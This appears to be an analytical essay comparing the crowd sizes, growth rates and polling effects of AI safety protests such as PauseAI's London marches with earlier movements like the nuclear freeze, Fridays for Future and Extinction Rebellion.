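He also thinks 150 is a bit low for PauseAI's half of the crowd, since more people registered through PauseAI than through Pull the Plug and many came for both. The registrations provide a rough check. PauseAI's sign-up page had 92 names at one point before the march and 227 in the end, by the commenter's count. If three-quarters of those who registered came, which is the higher estimate for June 2025, PauseAI's share was about 170. Using the lower estimate for June, it would be about 90.

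The marchers' aims are harder to establish. The demand in the press release was that the heads of the leading AI companies publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. Judged by that demand, the march was AI safety activism. But in the same document, Pull the Plug's spokesperson talked about harm to children and the public's lack of a say, and Assemble, a third partner, was there to promote citizens' assemblies.

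Transformer's reporter found a similar mixture in the crowd. Marchers often mentioned data centres and their water use. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were using their community's work without permission. One speaker, who had won a class action against Apple over app store prices, hardly mentioned AI. Some marchers did fear extinction, including a computer science graduate who doubted that current models were anywhere near catastrophic. None of the people the reporter asked had been following that week's dispute between Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and the Pentagon. The organisers had evidently reached people who do not keep up with AI news, as a mass movement needs to. That also means many of the 300 were probably not there because of advanced AI.

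*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, by da Rui and Fournes, gives a more hopeful account. They write that people who had joined the march over present-day harms came round to the idea of a pause, unprompted, at the assembly afterwards. Da Rui and Fournes helped to run the event, and they do not say how many people did so. The next big march by their partner, Pull the Plug, suggests that the agreement did not last, or at least did not change what the group asked for.

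That march took place in London on 5 December 2026, with Extinction Rebellion as co-organiser. Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* objects to misinformation, surveillance, data centres and the theft of copyright, and calls for democratic oversight and regulation, but not for a pause. The form lets people join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, so someone worried mainly about advanced AI would have had to choose "other". Pull The Plug's *About Us* says the group is not "anti-AI".

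Press reports of the day fit this description. In the Telugu-language article *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, Kumar (2026) lists job losses, inequality and the power of big companies among the marchers' concerns but gives no count. Mills reports hundreds of people and no arrests by mid-afternoon. Some carried placards reading "Stop AI before it stops us", so a few may have had advanced AI in mind, but the march belongs to wider anti-AI protest. It could easily be put in the wrong series because the February march had also used the name March Against the Machines, and the December march followed the same route, from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street, as one PauseAI had held two weeks earlier.

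The simplest solution is to classify each march by its published demand and give its size as a range. Under this rule, the February march counts as AI safety activism, with about 150 to 300 participants, and the December march does not. Surveying the marchers, as Saunders and colleagues did at Extinction Rebellion's protests, would be better, but nobody appears to have published such a survey for an AI march.

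Even PauseAI's supporters have mixed motives. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes's post, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. If the same was true in London, only about 75 of PauseAI's 150 marchers in February came mainly because of extinction. PauseAI also deliberately appeals to the other half. Its campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" starts with employment and moves on to catastrophic risk. The French chapter held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities as part of the campaign.

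### Volunteers, supporters and money

Miller estimated in 2026 that PauseAI UK had about 20 volunteers who each spent more than three hours a month helping behind the scenes, and perhaps 100 people who would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. Together, the 20 volunteers would have supplied at least 60 hours of work a month, and 60 hours is less than half of one full-time job. The group of 100 was two-thirds the size of PauseAI's estimated share of the February march, so the march may have drawn few people beyond the chapter's existing supporters, despite coverage by the BBC and MIT Technology Review.

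In an undated roadmap, PauseAI says its worldwide organisation has more than 2,000 members on its chat server and more than 100 volunteers, or about one volunteer for every 20 members.

By June 2026, according to da Rui and Fournes, twelve of PauseAI's 15 or more national groups had joined its first coordinated campaign, on an AI summit in India, so most were active enough to respond when asked. Participants sent thousands of emails to politicians in 14 countries, but there may have been far fewer participants than emails, because an email takes less than a minute with PauseAI's tool and one person can write to several politicians. About 80 people from 15 countries, or five or six per country, attended a training conference in Brussels in February, which is a better indication of the number of committed organisers.

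The French chapter had launched ten local groups since December 2025. Da Rui and Fournes write that newcomers were arriving faster than the organisation as a whole could absorb them, and they blame a lack of money. London had more PauseAI members than any other city, but Britain had only about 20 regular volunteers. That could be because there were too few staff to find work for newcomers, or because most newcomers lost interest once they saw what the work involved. More money would help a good deal with a staff shortage but much less with a loss of interest.

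PauseAI has spent an average of less than $200,000 a year since 2023. Da Rui and Fournes asked for $300,000 a year to keep the organisation going, about $1 million to expand as planned and about $3.5 million to grow faster. None of these figures includes PauseAI US. When they wrote, PauseAI had enough money to last until October 2026.

In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (25 November 2026), Gates still described grassroots groups as very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety field. Gates founded one such group, Humans in Control in the United States, and so knows their finances but is not a neutral judge of how much funding they deserve.

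### The events of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The same day, Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent. Within a week, the chief executives of both companies had spoken publicly about the danger. Irreplaceable collected these remarks on its page for the October walkout, next to a reminder of the 1982 nuclear freeze rally.

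This looks like what protest researchers call a trigger event, but its effect is hard to separate from that of other events at the time. Senator Bernie Sanders had introduced a bill to pause advanced AI development on 3 September, and Irreplaceable had launched in August. Foot also mentions news stories about AI agents hacking companies.

Sign-ups are the best evidence that participation rose suddenly. Foot reported on 18 September that tens of thousands of people had signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign in recent days. Miller said that growth had been fairly steady for three years "and then suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Foot does not say who counted the sign-ups or what signing up involved. Even 20,000 sign-ups would equal more than eight years of volunteer applications at the earlier worldwide rate of about 200 a month, though joining a list is much easier than applying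 to volunteer.

PauseAI UK's surge was probably of the same order as Extinction Rebellion's in April 2019, when 30,000 people signed up in nine days. But Extinction Rebellion's new supporters joined during a protest it had planned, while PauseAI UK's joined after a resignation it had not organised and could not repeat.

Campaigners demonstrated outside Downing Street within about a week of Coxon's resignation, on Tuesday 15 September according to Foot and on Wednesday 16 September according to International Business Times UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026). Neither gives an attendance figure. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer who has put her astrophysics degree on hold and who helped organise an emergency protest after the resignation, probably the same one. Da Rui and Fournes had argued in June that a sudden surge of participation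 helps only a movement that is already organised. PauseAI had set up a rapid-response system for such moments and had used it once, when Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos. In September it at least had volunteers like Rehman, who already knew how to run a protest.

The next large test of turnout was the National Walkout to Freeze AI on 20 October, six weeks after the resignation. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports protests across 50 American cities and college campuses. About two dozen people gathered at OpenAI's office in San Francisco, some with signs about water and data centres. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) reports dozens of students at Purchase, a campus of the State University of New York. Nobody appears to have published a national total. An average of 25 people at 50 sites would make 1,250, and an average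 of 100 would make 5,000, but two local reports are not enough to choose between these figures.

The walkout demanded a freeze, an AI safety demand, but Irreplaceable's appeal also covered jobs, privacy, climate and surveillance, so it is best treated as a mixed event. Its small crowds are still surprising, given a month of alarming headlines and partners that included national unions and campaign groups. Turnout may have suffered because a Tuesday walkout requires people to leave work or class, and because the organiser had existed for only two months. Even so, many of the people who know most about AI risk live in the Bay Area, and only about two dozen people protested outside OpenAI. That fits Holly Elmore's view that such people tend not to like protesting.

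PauseAI's London march on 21 November is the clearest sign of growth in turnout. Mills reports around 1,000 protesters, a figure that seems to come from PauseAI, which called the march its largest rally to date. *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish state news agency Anadolu Ajansı, says "hundreds". It uses the same word for the February march, so the word could mean anything from 300 people to nearly 1,000. There seems to be no count by the police, the BBC or the Guardian to narrow this range.

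A turnout of 1,000 in November would mean that growth had accelerated only if the February baseline is PauseAI's 150 marchers rather than the whole crowd of 300. With a baseline of 300, turnout rose by a factor of 3.3 in just under nine months, after rising fourfold in the eight months from June 2025 (taking 75 as the June figure), so growth slowed slightly despite the events of September. If only PauseAI's marchers count, turnout rose almost sevenfold after doubling in the earlier period, so growth clearly accelerated. The second comparison is probably fairer, because Anadolu Ajansı names PauseAI as the only organiser in November. But it also depends on the organisers' count, and with a crowd of 500 the increase would be little more than threefold.

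Some months before September, the British chapter had already set a goal of holding a protest at least twice as large as the February march, which meant at least 600 people. It also claimed that its protests were doubling in size every seven months, a rate that would have taken them from 300 people to about 700 by late November. If the chapter would otherwise have reached one of these figures, the events of September added perhaps 300 or 400 people to the march. That is a small number compared with the tens of thousands of sign-ups, though many of the new supporters must have lived too far from London to come. At most 5 percent of them can have marched, even if there were only 20,000 sign-ups and everyone in the crowd was a new recruit.

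The ages in the table start from PauseAI's launch in April 2023, even for events that other groups organised. Irreplaceable had launched two months before the walkout, and Pull the Plug was about a year old in December 2026.

| Movement | Date | Age in months | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety activism | 23 May 2023 | 1 | A handful in Brussels | Da Rui and Fournes |
| AI safety activism | 2023 | 8 or less | 2 at first British protest | Foot |
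| AI safety activism | 21 October 2023 | 6 | Protests planned at 7 locations in 6 countries | *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever* |
| AI safety activism | November 2023 | 7 | About 20 in Britain | Commenter on PauseAI UK's figures |
| AI safety activism | May 2024 | 13 | About 20 in Britain | Commenter on PauseAI UK's figures |
| AI safety activism | June 2025 | 26 | 40 to 75 at Google DeepMind, London | Commenter on PauseAI UK's figures |
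| AI safety activism, joint march | 28 February 2026 | 34 | London: 300 at peak, of whom about 150 with PauseAI; 500 over the day (Pull the Plug) | Transformer; Joseph Miller |
| AI safety activism | 2026, before September | 34 to 40 | About 20 regular and 100 occasional volunteers in Britain | Joseph Miller |
| AI safety activism | June 2026 | 38 | More than 15 national groups; about 200 volunteer applications a month; under $600,000 spent since 2023 | Da Rui and Fournes |
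| AI safety activism | September 2026 | 41 | Tens of thousands of new sign-ups in Britain | Foot |
| AI safety activism | 15 or 16 September 2026 | 41 | Downing Street protest, no count | Foot; International Business Times UK |
| Mixed | 20 October 2026 | 42 | Protests across 50 US cities and campuses; about two dozen people at OpenAI; no national total | KQED |
| AI safety activism | 21 November 2026 | 43 | London: around 1,000 (organisers); "hundreds" (press) | Mills; Anadolu Ajansı |
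| Wider anti-AI protest | 5 December 2026 | 44 | Hundreds in London | Mills |

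## The counts compared by age and population

AI safety activism drew far smaller crowds than the three earlier movements at every age where the counts can be compared, and adjusting for each country's population changes little. The table gives peak turnout up to each age, with a month's leeway, and the turnout per million residents in brackets. Each movement's age starts at its public launch or first protest.

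| Movement and country | 6 months | 12 months | 26 months | 42 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze, United States | No crowd count | No crowd count | 750,000 to 1 million (3,200 to 4,300) | Past its peak |
| Fridays for Future, Germany | 300,000 (3,600) | 1.4 million (16,900) | Past its peak | Past its peak |
| Fridays for Future, Britain | No national count | 350,000 (5,200) | Past its peak | Past its peak |
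| Extinction Rebellion, Britain | 6,000 (90) | No reliable crowd count | No reliable crowd count | No reliable crowd count |
| AI safety activism, Britain | About 20 (0.3) | About 20 (0.3) | 40 to 75 (0.6 to 1.1) | 300 to 1,000 (4 to 14) |

The shares are based on assumed populations of about 232 million in the United States in 1982, 83 million in Germany and 67 million in Britain in 2019, and 70 million in Britain in 2026. Germany has its own row because organisers published national totals there for both the March and September strikes of 2019. British counts represent AI safety activism because no other country has a comparable series.

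At about 26 months old, the freeze campaign drew some 750,000 people in New York (0.3 percent of Americans), while PauseAI drew at most 75 in London (0.0001 percent of Britons). The freeze crowd was 10,000 times as large, or about 3,000 times as large relative to population. In Berlin in 2019, organisers counted 2.7 times as many people as the police did. If the New York figure was too high by the same factor, the freeze crowd was still more than 1,000 times as large relative to population.

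Of the three campaigns, Extinction Rebellion is the closest in size to AI safety activism, but it had about 6,000 people on the Thames bridges 17 days after its launch. PauseAI's march in November 2026, when the group was 43 months old, matched the low estimate for Extinction Rebellion's launch day only if Mills's reported figure of 1,000 is right.

Dividing by national population is a crude adjustment, and it probably favors PauseAI too much in the comparison with the freeze. Most Americans lived too far from New York to attend a rally there, whereas London is a few hours by train from most of Britain.

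The freeze can be compared with AI safety activism in the same country, the United States. In March 2026, when AI safety activism was 35 months old, a march called Stop the AI Race went past AI companies' offices in San Francisco. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, an account by one of the speakers, suggests a crowd of about 150. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts it between a few dozen and a couple of hundred. A crowd of 150 is less than one person per million Americans, and the freeze had drawn 5,000 times as many people at a younger age.

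### A later start date for AI safety activism

April 2023 may be too early a start date, because the public had known ChatGPT for less than five months and Joseph Miller did not spend most of his time on PauseAI UK until about June 2025. If the count starts in June 2025, the joint march of 300 people falls at eight months and the November march at 17. Fridays for Future had 350,000 people on British streets at 13 months, so the later start date hardly changes the gap.

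The latest reasonable start date is 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and the risk of extinction became headline news. Counting from then, AI safety activism was two and a half months old when PauseAI marched in November. Extinction Rebellion's best count at that age was still 6,000, six times PauseAI's figure if 1,000 people marched and twelve times if 500 did. The freeze campaign and Fridays for Future have no usable crowd counts that early. The freeze had attracted little notice in its first months, and Fridays for Future was still a few weeks away from its strikes in 150 cities. On this start date, AI safety activism was not clearly behind either of those two.

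But that date ignores more than three years of preparation, so a fair comparison would also date the older movements from their own breakthroughs. The freeze took 19 months to get from the Massachusetts votes to the New York rally. On that schedule, AI safety activism would have until April 2028 to hold a comparable rally. A British march would need about 226,000 people to match the New York rally per head, and a crowd of 1,000 would have to double roughly every two months to reach that size in time. PauseAI's protests have not grown that fast between any two usable counts.

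### The doubling time of PauseAI's protests

Miller gave his estimate that British protests double in size about every seven months in *One year of PauseAI UK*, published on 5 June 2026. It can be checked with a short formula. If a crowd grows at a constant percentage rate from N1 to N2 people in t months, its doubling time T is

T = t × ln 2 / ln(N2/N1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to the British counts.

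| Period | Months | First count | Last count | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to February 2026 | 28 | 20 | 300 (whole march) | 7.2 |
| November 2023 to February 2026 | 28 | 20 | 150 (PauseAI's share) | 9.6 |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | 8 | 75 | 300 (whole march) | 4.0 |
| June 2025 to February 2026 | 8 | 75 | 150 (PauseAI's share) | 8.0 |
| February to November 2026 | 8.75 | 300 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
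| February to November 2026 | 8.75 | 150 | 1,000 | 3.2 |
| February to November 2026 | 8.75 | 300 | 500 | 11.9 |
| November 2023 to November 2026 | 36.5 | 20 | 1,000 | 6.5 |
| November 2023 to November 2026 | 36.5 | 20 | 500 | 7.9 |

Seven months is a fair average for the period before Miller wrote, if the whole February march counts as PauseAI's. It also fits what happened afterwards reasonably well, since it implied about 700 marchers for November, well within the reported range.

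The results for 2026 alone range from 3 to 12 months because the period is so short. If one of the counts is off by a factor of two, the number of doublings is off by exactly one. That error greatly changes the result for growth from 300 to 1,000, which is only 1.7 doublings, but matters much less for growth from 20 to 1,000, which is 5.6 doublings.

In its press release, PauseAI claimed little more than 300 people for the February march. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a media volunteer who was on the march writes of "thousands of other people". If 2,000 had come, PauseAI's November march would have been half the size of February's, reversing the trend. The higher count seems unlikely, because organisers rarely understate a crowd by a factor of six.

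A commenter on Miller's post objected that the claim rested on very few data points, including a joint march, and that turnout at protests specifically for a pause did not look clearly exponential. Miller accepted most of this, and said that turnout had also varied with the work he put into organising. He had not meant seven months as a precise figure. His main point was that the protests were growing and the growth was accelerating.

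The figures are better evidence of growth than of acceleration. If everyone at the joint march is counted, the doubling time lengthened from four months to five after February 2026. It shortened from eight months to about three only if the February figure is PauseAI's share and the November figure is the organisers'. Miller also pointed to sign-ups, which avoid the problem of joint marches because PauseAI kept its own list. They rose from just over 100 in June 2025 to 227 in February 2026, a doubling time of just under seven months. This decently supports his estimate, though it rests on two events.

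The earlier movements grew faster in their growth phases than AI safety activism has. The organisers' totals for Fridays for Future in Germany doubled every 2.8 months between March and September 2019. Extinction Rebellion's turnout at least doubled twice in the 17 days between its launch and the bridge blockades. The freeze has no doubling time on this measure because no earlier rally has a count to compare with the one in New York.

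A constant rate is also of little use for predicting the distant future. Starting from 1,000 people in November 2026, PauseAI would match the New York crowd in the middle of 2032 if its numbers doubled every seven months, or in late 2030 if they doubled every five. None of the earlier movements kept up a constant rate for even two years, so PauseAI would have to sustain one for longer than any of them did to meet either date.

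### Steady growth or bursts

Miller pictures a bell curve of how much evidence people need before they worry about superhuman AI. As AI improves, more people see enough evidence to worry, and he sees PauseAI's job as giving them something to do. He therefore prefers to measure the movement's progress against AI capabilities rather than in years.

The bell curve does not by itself produce a constant doubling time. If the evidence grows at an even pace and at first persuades only people whose thresholds are at least five standard deviations below the average, moving from five standard deviations to four multiplies the number of worried people by about 110. The next three steps multiply it by 43, 17 and 7. The growth rate would therefore be highest at the start and then fall, unless the evidence accelerated, which it may well do, since Miller expects capabilities to improve exponentially. But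 nobody has measured people's thresholds, so the model can fit almost any curve.

Improvements in AI explain the flat periods less well. AI improved a good deal between November 2023 and February 2025, yet British protests did not grow. Better AI should also raise turnout everywhere at about the same time. PauseAI's San Francisco protests had drawn a roughly constant 25 to 40 people, by their organiser's account. About 150 people then marched in the city in March 2026, and about two dozen gathered at OpenAI's office there during the October walkout, a month before London's largest march. Local organising seems to explain such differences better than the state of the technology.

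On the other account, movements go through long quiet stretches broken by trigger events. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes borrow the idea of a "moment of the whirlwind" from the writers Mark and Paul Engler. This is a time when far more people take part than the movement's usual supporters, and changes that had seemed politically impossible briefly become achievable. They hold that only a movement already in place can use such a moment, so a small protest in a quiet year is worth holding for the organisers it trains, whatever its turnout.

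Supporters of this view cite the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. Mass protests followed in Germany, which had a strong environmental movement, but there were few in other countries that had received the same news. The example is suggestive, but Germans had argued about nuclear power for decades, so they may have been readier to protest whether or not organisations led them.

Miller's hope of a million marchers depends on such a burst. The commenter calculated that doubling every seven months would produce a protest of only about 10,000 by February 2029, by which time some forecasters expected AI to outperform top human experts. An AI catastrophe would have to make that crowd 100 times larger to reach a million. The commenter gave the trend a 50 percent chance of continuing, a sufficiently alarming event a 10 percent chance, and the government a 10 percent chance of then acting, for a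 combined chance of 0.5 percent. Miller replied, correctly, that the last two are not independent, since a government is much more likely to act after a disaster. He also put the chance of the event itself at about 30 percent. If the government had a 50 percent chance of acting after a disaster, combining that with Miller's 30 percent and the commenter's 50 percent for the trend would give 7.5 percent, fifteen times the original estimate.

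Sceptics doubt that small protests do much to prepare for large ones. In an online debate over PauseAI's tactics, one argued that a movement which has not grown for many months is unlikely to start growing, and that founding it early gains little. This sceptic had taken part in the campaign against the Stop Online Piracy Act, an American copyright bill, and in protests against a new railway station in Stuttgart. Both seemed to become large almost at once, after heavy media and online coverage. An organiser of AI protests answered that such crowds draw on earlier organising, even when outsiders cannot see it. Another participant noted that southern Germany had a long history of environmental protest before the station protests.

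The disagreement is partly about whether other groups' earlier organising counts. If unions, churches and environmental groups can supply the organisation when a shock comes, AI safety activism need not spend years building its own. The October 2026 walkout, which had union and campaign-group partners, was a rough test of this, and its known crowds were small. PauseAI's London protests went 15 months without growing and then drew several times as many people within a year, which counts against a strict version of the sceptical view. A sceptic could fairly reply that a march of 1,000 does not yet show a movement taking off.

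Extinction Rebellion fits the burst account best. Its number of chapters was doubling every four months between February and June 2019. The doubling time then lengthened to nearly eight months over the summer and to 25 months between October 2019 and April 2020. But its two large surges followed its own protests, so it did not have to wait for an outside shock. Its local groups were only months old when they absorbed the recruits of April 2019, which suggests that preparation need not take years.

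Fridays for Future is harder to explain. It grew in jumps, on dates its organisers had agreed in advance, and far too quickly for new evidence about the climate to be the cause. But it had no organisation at all in August 2018, which fits poorly with the claim that only an existing movement can take advantage of an opportunity. Imitation is a better explanation, because each strike showed pupils elsewhere how easily they could organise one themselves.

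The freeze campaign spread over more than two years, from 62 Massachusetts towns to a ballot covering a third of the national electorate, with no single obvious shock behind it. Its growth looks steady, but it did not simply track the technology, because nuclear weapons had existed for 35 years when the campaign began. Its only huge crowd gathered on a date set by the United Nations calendar.

AI safety activism fits either account, depending on the measure. Miller told Foot that growth before September 2026 had been "an exponential curve mimicking the curve of AI". The sign-ups that month were plainly a burst, but the November march was not clearly one, since a crowd of about 700 would have been on trend. The next marches should help distinguish between the accounts. If 1,000 people came in November, a seven-month doubling time implies 2,000 by June 2027, while a burst that has passed would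 leave crowds flat or smaller.

### Unequal starting resources

The earlier movements could recruit whole groups of people who already knew one another. The freeze had peace groups, churches and unions, and the two climate movements could draw on a large environmental movement. AI safety activism grew out of a research field that, according to Transformer, had long kept the public out by design and relied on papers, private meetings and direct access to policymakers. In a survey of 17 prominent experts about the field's mistakes, insularity was among the most common answers.

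Volunteers handed out flyers for the San Francisco march, but the speaker said that virtually everyone who came knew someone else who was going. The speaker likened it to filling a bar for a friend's band. Recruitment through friends can grow faster when the friends belong to many different circles than when they all belong to the same one. Transformer's reporter saw a crowd of mostly men, nearly all of them white. Most of the marchers seemed to believe that AI would probably kill everyone, and people with that view had mostly stayed away from earlier protests. This is encouraging for organisers, because such people may be less reluctant to protest than Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has suggested.

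Schools gave Fridays for Future an advantage that no other movement on the list had. Pupils of the same age gather in one building every weekday, so one pupil can reach hundreds of others in a morning, and those who strike miss only a few lessons. Organizers of the October walkout tried to use workplaces and campuses in a similar way, but an employee who walks out may lose pay. Extinction Rebellion, whose marchers were mostly adults, is therefore a fairer comparison for AI safety activism than Fridays for Future.

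Accounting for social media, by contrast, widens the gap between AI safety activism and the freeze campaign beyond what the raw counts suggest. The freeze had to spread by post, telephone and public meeting, while the three later movements could reach strangers online at almost no cost. Even so, AI safety activism drew smaller crowds than the freeze. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* that digital tools let movements assemble enormous marches without first building the organisation that older movements needed. If so, a crowd of a given size was evidence of more organisation in 1982 than it is now.

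The lack of visible harm is a more plausible excuse for AI safety activism's smaller numbers. By the time of the freeze, people had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and by 2018 many had lived through floods, fires or heatwaves that scientists linked to climate change. The catastrophe that AI safety activists fear has not happened, and most people encounter AI as a chatbot. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer in spring 2026 that talk of extinction would not bring out hundreds of people, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres would. PauseAI's November march did draw hundreds. The wider march two weeks later, which led with the kind of grievances McCoy recommended, was not obviously bigger. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026) gives the same vague figure for it as Mills. The freeze also weakens the excuse,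 because its supporters feared a war that had not begun.

Money explains less of the early gap than PauseAI implies in its appeals. Extinction Rebellion had raised less than £200,000 in 2019 when its April protest began. PauseAI spends a comparable amount worldwide, almost $200,000 a year, but Extinction Rebellion drew far larger crowds and raised most of its money after people had started to join.

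Miller nevertheless expects staff to make a large difference. He put the chance of recruiting 10,000 dedicated British volunteers before AI transforms society at about 20 percent with the chapter's existing funding, and at about 50 percent with ten staff. A dedicated volunteer here means someone who gives five hours a month, including time at protests. Growing to 10,000 from the 20 regular volunteers he had in mid-2026 would take nine doublings, or just over five years at seven months each. Money probably helps most right after a burst of growth, when someone has to contact the new supporters before they lose interest.

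## Polls and votes before and after the protests

A protest reaches far more people through the news than on the street, so its effect on people who didn't attend may matter more than its turnout. Polls and elections can show that effect only if it is clear what they measure, because support for a demand can change without the issue becoming more prominent, and people may dislike protesters while agreeing with them. In 2019, more Britons opposed Extinction Rebellion's disruption of London than supported it, but a record share named the environment as a top issue.

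### Isolating the effect of a protest

The simplest method is to poll one sample of people before a protest and another afterwards. The difference between the two polls includes any effect of the protest, but also chance differences between the samples, any existing trend and the effect of other news. Only the chance differences are easy to calculate. Two polls of 1,000 people each, with results near 50 percent, can differ by about 4 points through chance alone. Each poll would need about 39,000 people to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real change of 1 point.

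A panel, which re-interviews the same people, is more precise. The variance of the average change is

2σ²(1 − r)/n

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, r is the correlation between a person's answers in the two interviews, and n is the number of people. For two separate samples, r is zero. If r is 0.8, a panel gives the same precision with a fifth as many people. It also shows who changed their minds. But some people drop out between interviews, and a panel cannot separate the protest from other news in the same weeks.

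Comparing places helps with that problem. If opinion changes more in counties with large protests than in counties with small ones, national news is a less likely explanation, because it reached both. But the comparison also leaves out any effect the protest had on the whole country through national television.

Researchers can also use surveys that run all year. Whether a person is interviewed just before or just after a protest is largely due to chance, so researchers can compare the two groups. Limiting the comparison to a few weeks leaves little time for slow trends to affect the result. They can also repeat the calculation with invented protest dates, and if those seem to have an effect too, something is wrong with the method.

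### Extinction Rebellion in April 2019

The polling company YouGov regularly asks Britons to choose up to three of the most important issues facing the country. *Polls reveal surge in concern in UK about climate change* (Barasi, 2019) reports that 9 percent chose the environment in the last three polls of 2017 and 17 percent in the three polls before mid-April 2019. In a poll on 29 and 30 April, just after Extinction Rebellion's 11-day protest in London, the figure was 24 percent, about level with the economy and immigration. YouGov found that it was 27 percent by early June, behind only Brexit and health.

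The rise from 9 to 17 percent took about 16 months, or half a point a month. It began before either Extinction Rebellion or Fridays for Future existed, so neither can have started it, though both may have contributed from late 2018. At half a point a month, the environment's share would have grown by about a quarter of a point in the second half of April. It grew by 7 points, so nearly all of the jump needs a separate explanation.

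Extinction Rebellion is the obvious explanation for the change in the polls, but David Attenborough's documentary and Greta Thunberg's visit to London fell in the same weeks, and a national poll series cannot separate their effects. Thunberg came as the best-known member of a protest movement, so an effect of her visit would still count in favour of climate activism, if not of blocking roads, while an effect of the documentary would not.

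Jumps of this kind are rare. Barasi studied how UN conferences, scientific reports, extreme weather and protests affected British concern between 2006 and 2014, and found only one change as fast, after the floods of winter 2013–14. YouGov's figure for the environment reached 23 percent in February 2014 but halved within two weeks. The 2019 increase had not faded almost six weeks after the protest ended, which suggests that it was more than a reaction to two weeks of news coverage.

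Kenward and Brick (2024), in *Large-Scale Disruptive Activism Strengthened Environmental Attitudes in the United Kingdom*, interviewed 832 adults around the start of the same protest, then re-interviewed 540 of them during it and 442 in late May and early June. Average environmental concern rose by 0.06 standard deviations during the protest, and by the last wave it was 0.16 above its starting level. Both increases were statistically significant but small. A rise of 0.16 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 56th percentile.

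Awareness of Extinction Rebellion changed far more, rising from 9 percent beforehand to 48 percent during the protest and 50 percent afterwards. If the protest made people more concerned, concern should have risen most among those who had just learned of the group. But the 250 people who first heard of Extinction Rebellion between the first two interviews did not become significantly more concerned than the 223 who still had not heard of it. The test is imperfect, since people could see blocked roads on the news without learning who had blocked them.

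Kenward and Brick also ran an experiment within the first 31 hours of the protest, before most people had seen much coverage. They randomly assigned 1,441 people to a BBC clip about the protest, a Daily Mail article about it, a video made by Extinction Rebellion, or an unrelated clip about Shakespeare's house. None of the material about the protest raised environmental concern on average. Extinction Rebellion's video made people more dissatisfied with government action and considerably more supportive of the disruption. The BBC clip raised support for the disruption slightly. The Daily Mail article did not change support for the disruption, but it slightly reduced willingness to take part in activism and support for a citizens' assembly.

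These differences between news sources help to explain why the panel's views of the disruption moved further apart while average support for it did not change significantly.

The evidence that the protest raised concern is therefore mainly its timing. Kenward and Brick think the protest was the main cause of the jump in YouGov's series, and they may be right, because a scale of general worry could miss a change in which problems people put first. But the Attenborough documentary fits the timing about as well. Extinction Rebellion collected their data, and Kenward was a member who had taken part in the protest. They did register most of their hypotheses before analysing the data, and they published several results that did not help the group.

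*Do protests influence environmental attitudes?* (Kountouris and Williams, 2022) used a separate household survey whose interviews happened to take place before and after the same protest. People interviewed afterwards were less likely to oppose green policies and behaviour, but also less willing to pay extra for environmentally friendly products. Views on the severity and imminence of environmental crises did not change, which is another reason to treat the rise in concern that Kenward and Brick found as small and uncertain.

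Polls from those weeks show a similar gap between supporting a goal and being willing to make sacrifices for it. Barasi cites a Sky Data poll in which 60 percent approved of Extinction Rebellion's target of net-zero emissions by 2025. In another Sky Data poll, only 28 percent said they would significantly reduce their air travel or give it up. The wording of the question mattered a good deal, since 51 percent told the polling company ComRes that they would skip at least one overseas trip a year.

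### Opposition to Extinction Rebellion's methods

In the same ComRes poll, 54 percent agreed that climate change threatens human extinction, but only 22 percent backed Extinction Rebellion's strategies and 32 percent did not, according to the Washington Examiner's *Majority of British adults convinced climate change could lead to human extinction*.

YouGov measured opinion of those methods twice during the group's next large protest, in October 2019. On 7 October, the day it began, YouGov (2019) asked 1,611 adults about plans to disrupt roads and public transport to "shut down London", and 37 percent supported them while 53 percent opposed them. On 15 October, YouGov put a similar question to 3,482 adults and found 36 percent in support and 54 percent opposed. Chance alone could produce a change of 3 points with samples of that size. A week of blocked roads had not noticeably turned people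 against the tactic, which a majority had opposed from the start.

Supporters of the campaign did not back every action taken in its name. That month some activists climbed onto the roof of a London Underground train at Canning Town, and commuters dragged them off. YouGov found that 60 percent of Britons sympathised more with the commuters and 13 percent more with the protesters. Among Labour voters, 55 percent had supported the wider disruption, but only 22 percent sympathised more with the protesters at Canning Town. YouGov asked people to choose a side, which exaggerates the drop in support, but the wording is unlikely to explain all of it.

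### Fridays for Future and German voters

The evidence from Germany is stronger, partly because the school strikes took place in so many towns and partly because voters associated one party, the Greens, with climate policy. Fabel, Flückiger and colleagues (2024) report in *The relationship between the youth-led "Fridays for Future" climate movement and voting* that the share of Germans naming environmental protection as one of the most pressing political issues rose from around 10 percent to almost 60 percent during 2019, while strikes were spreading. But worried people are more likely to strike, so concern and strikes would have risen together even if the strikes had persuaded nobody.

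Fabel and colleagues therefore compared counties. For nearly 4,000 climate protests, they used mobile phone data to estimate how many more people than usual travelled from each county to places with a protest that day. They added up these extra journeys to give each county a participation score. They then measured how each county's Green vote had changed since the previous election of the same kind, whether European, federal or state. Measuring changes removes the effect of permanent differences between places such as a university town and a farming district.

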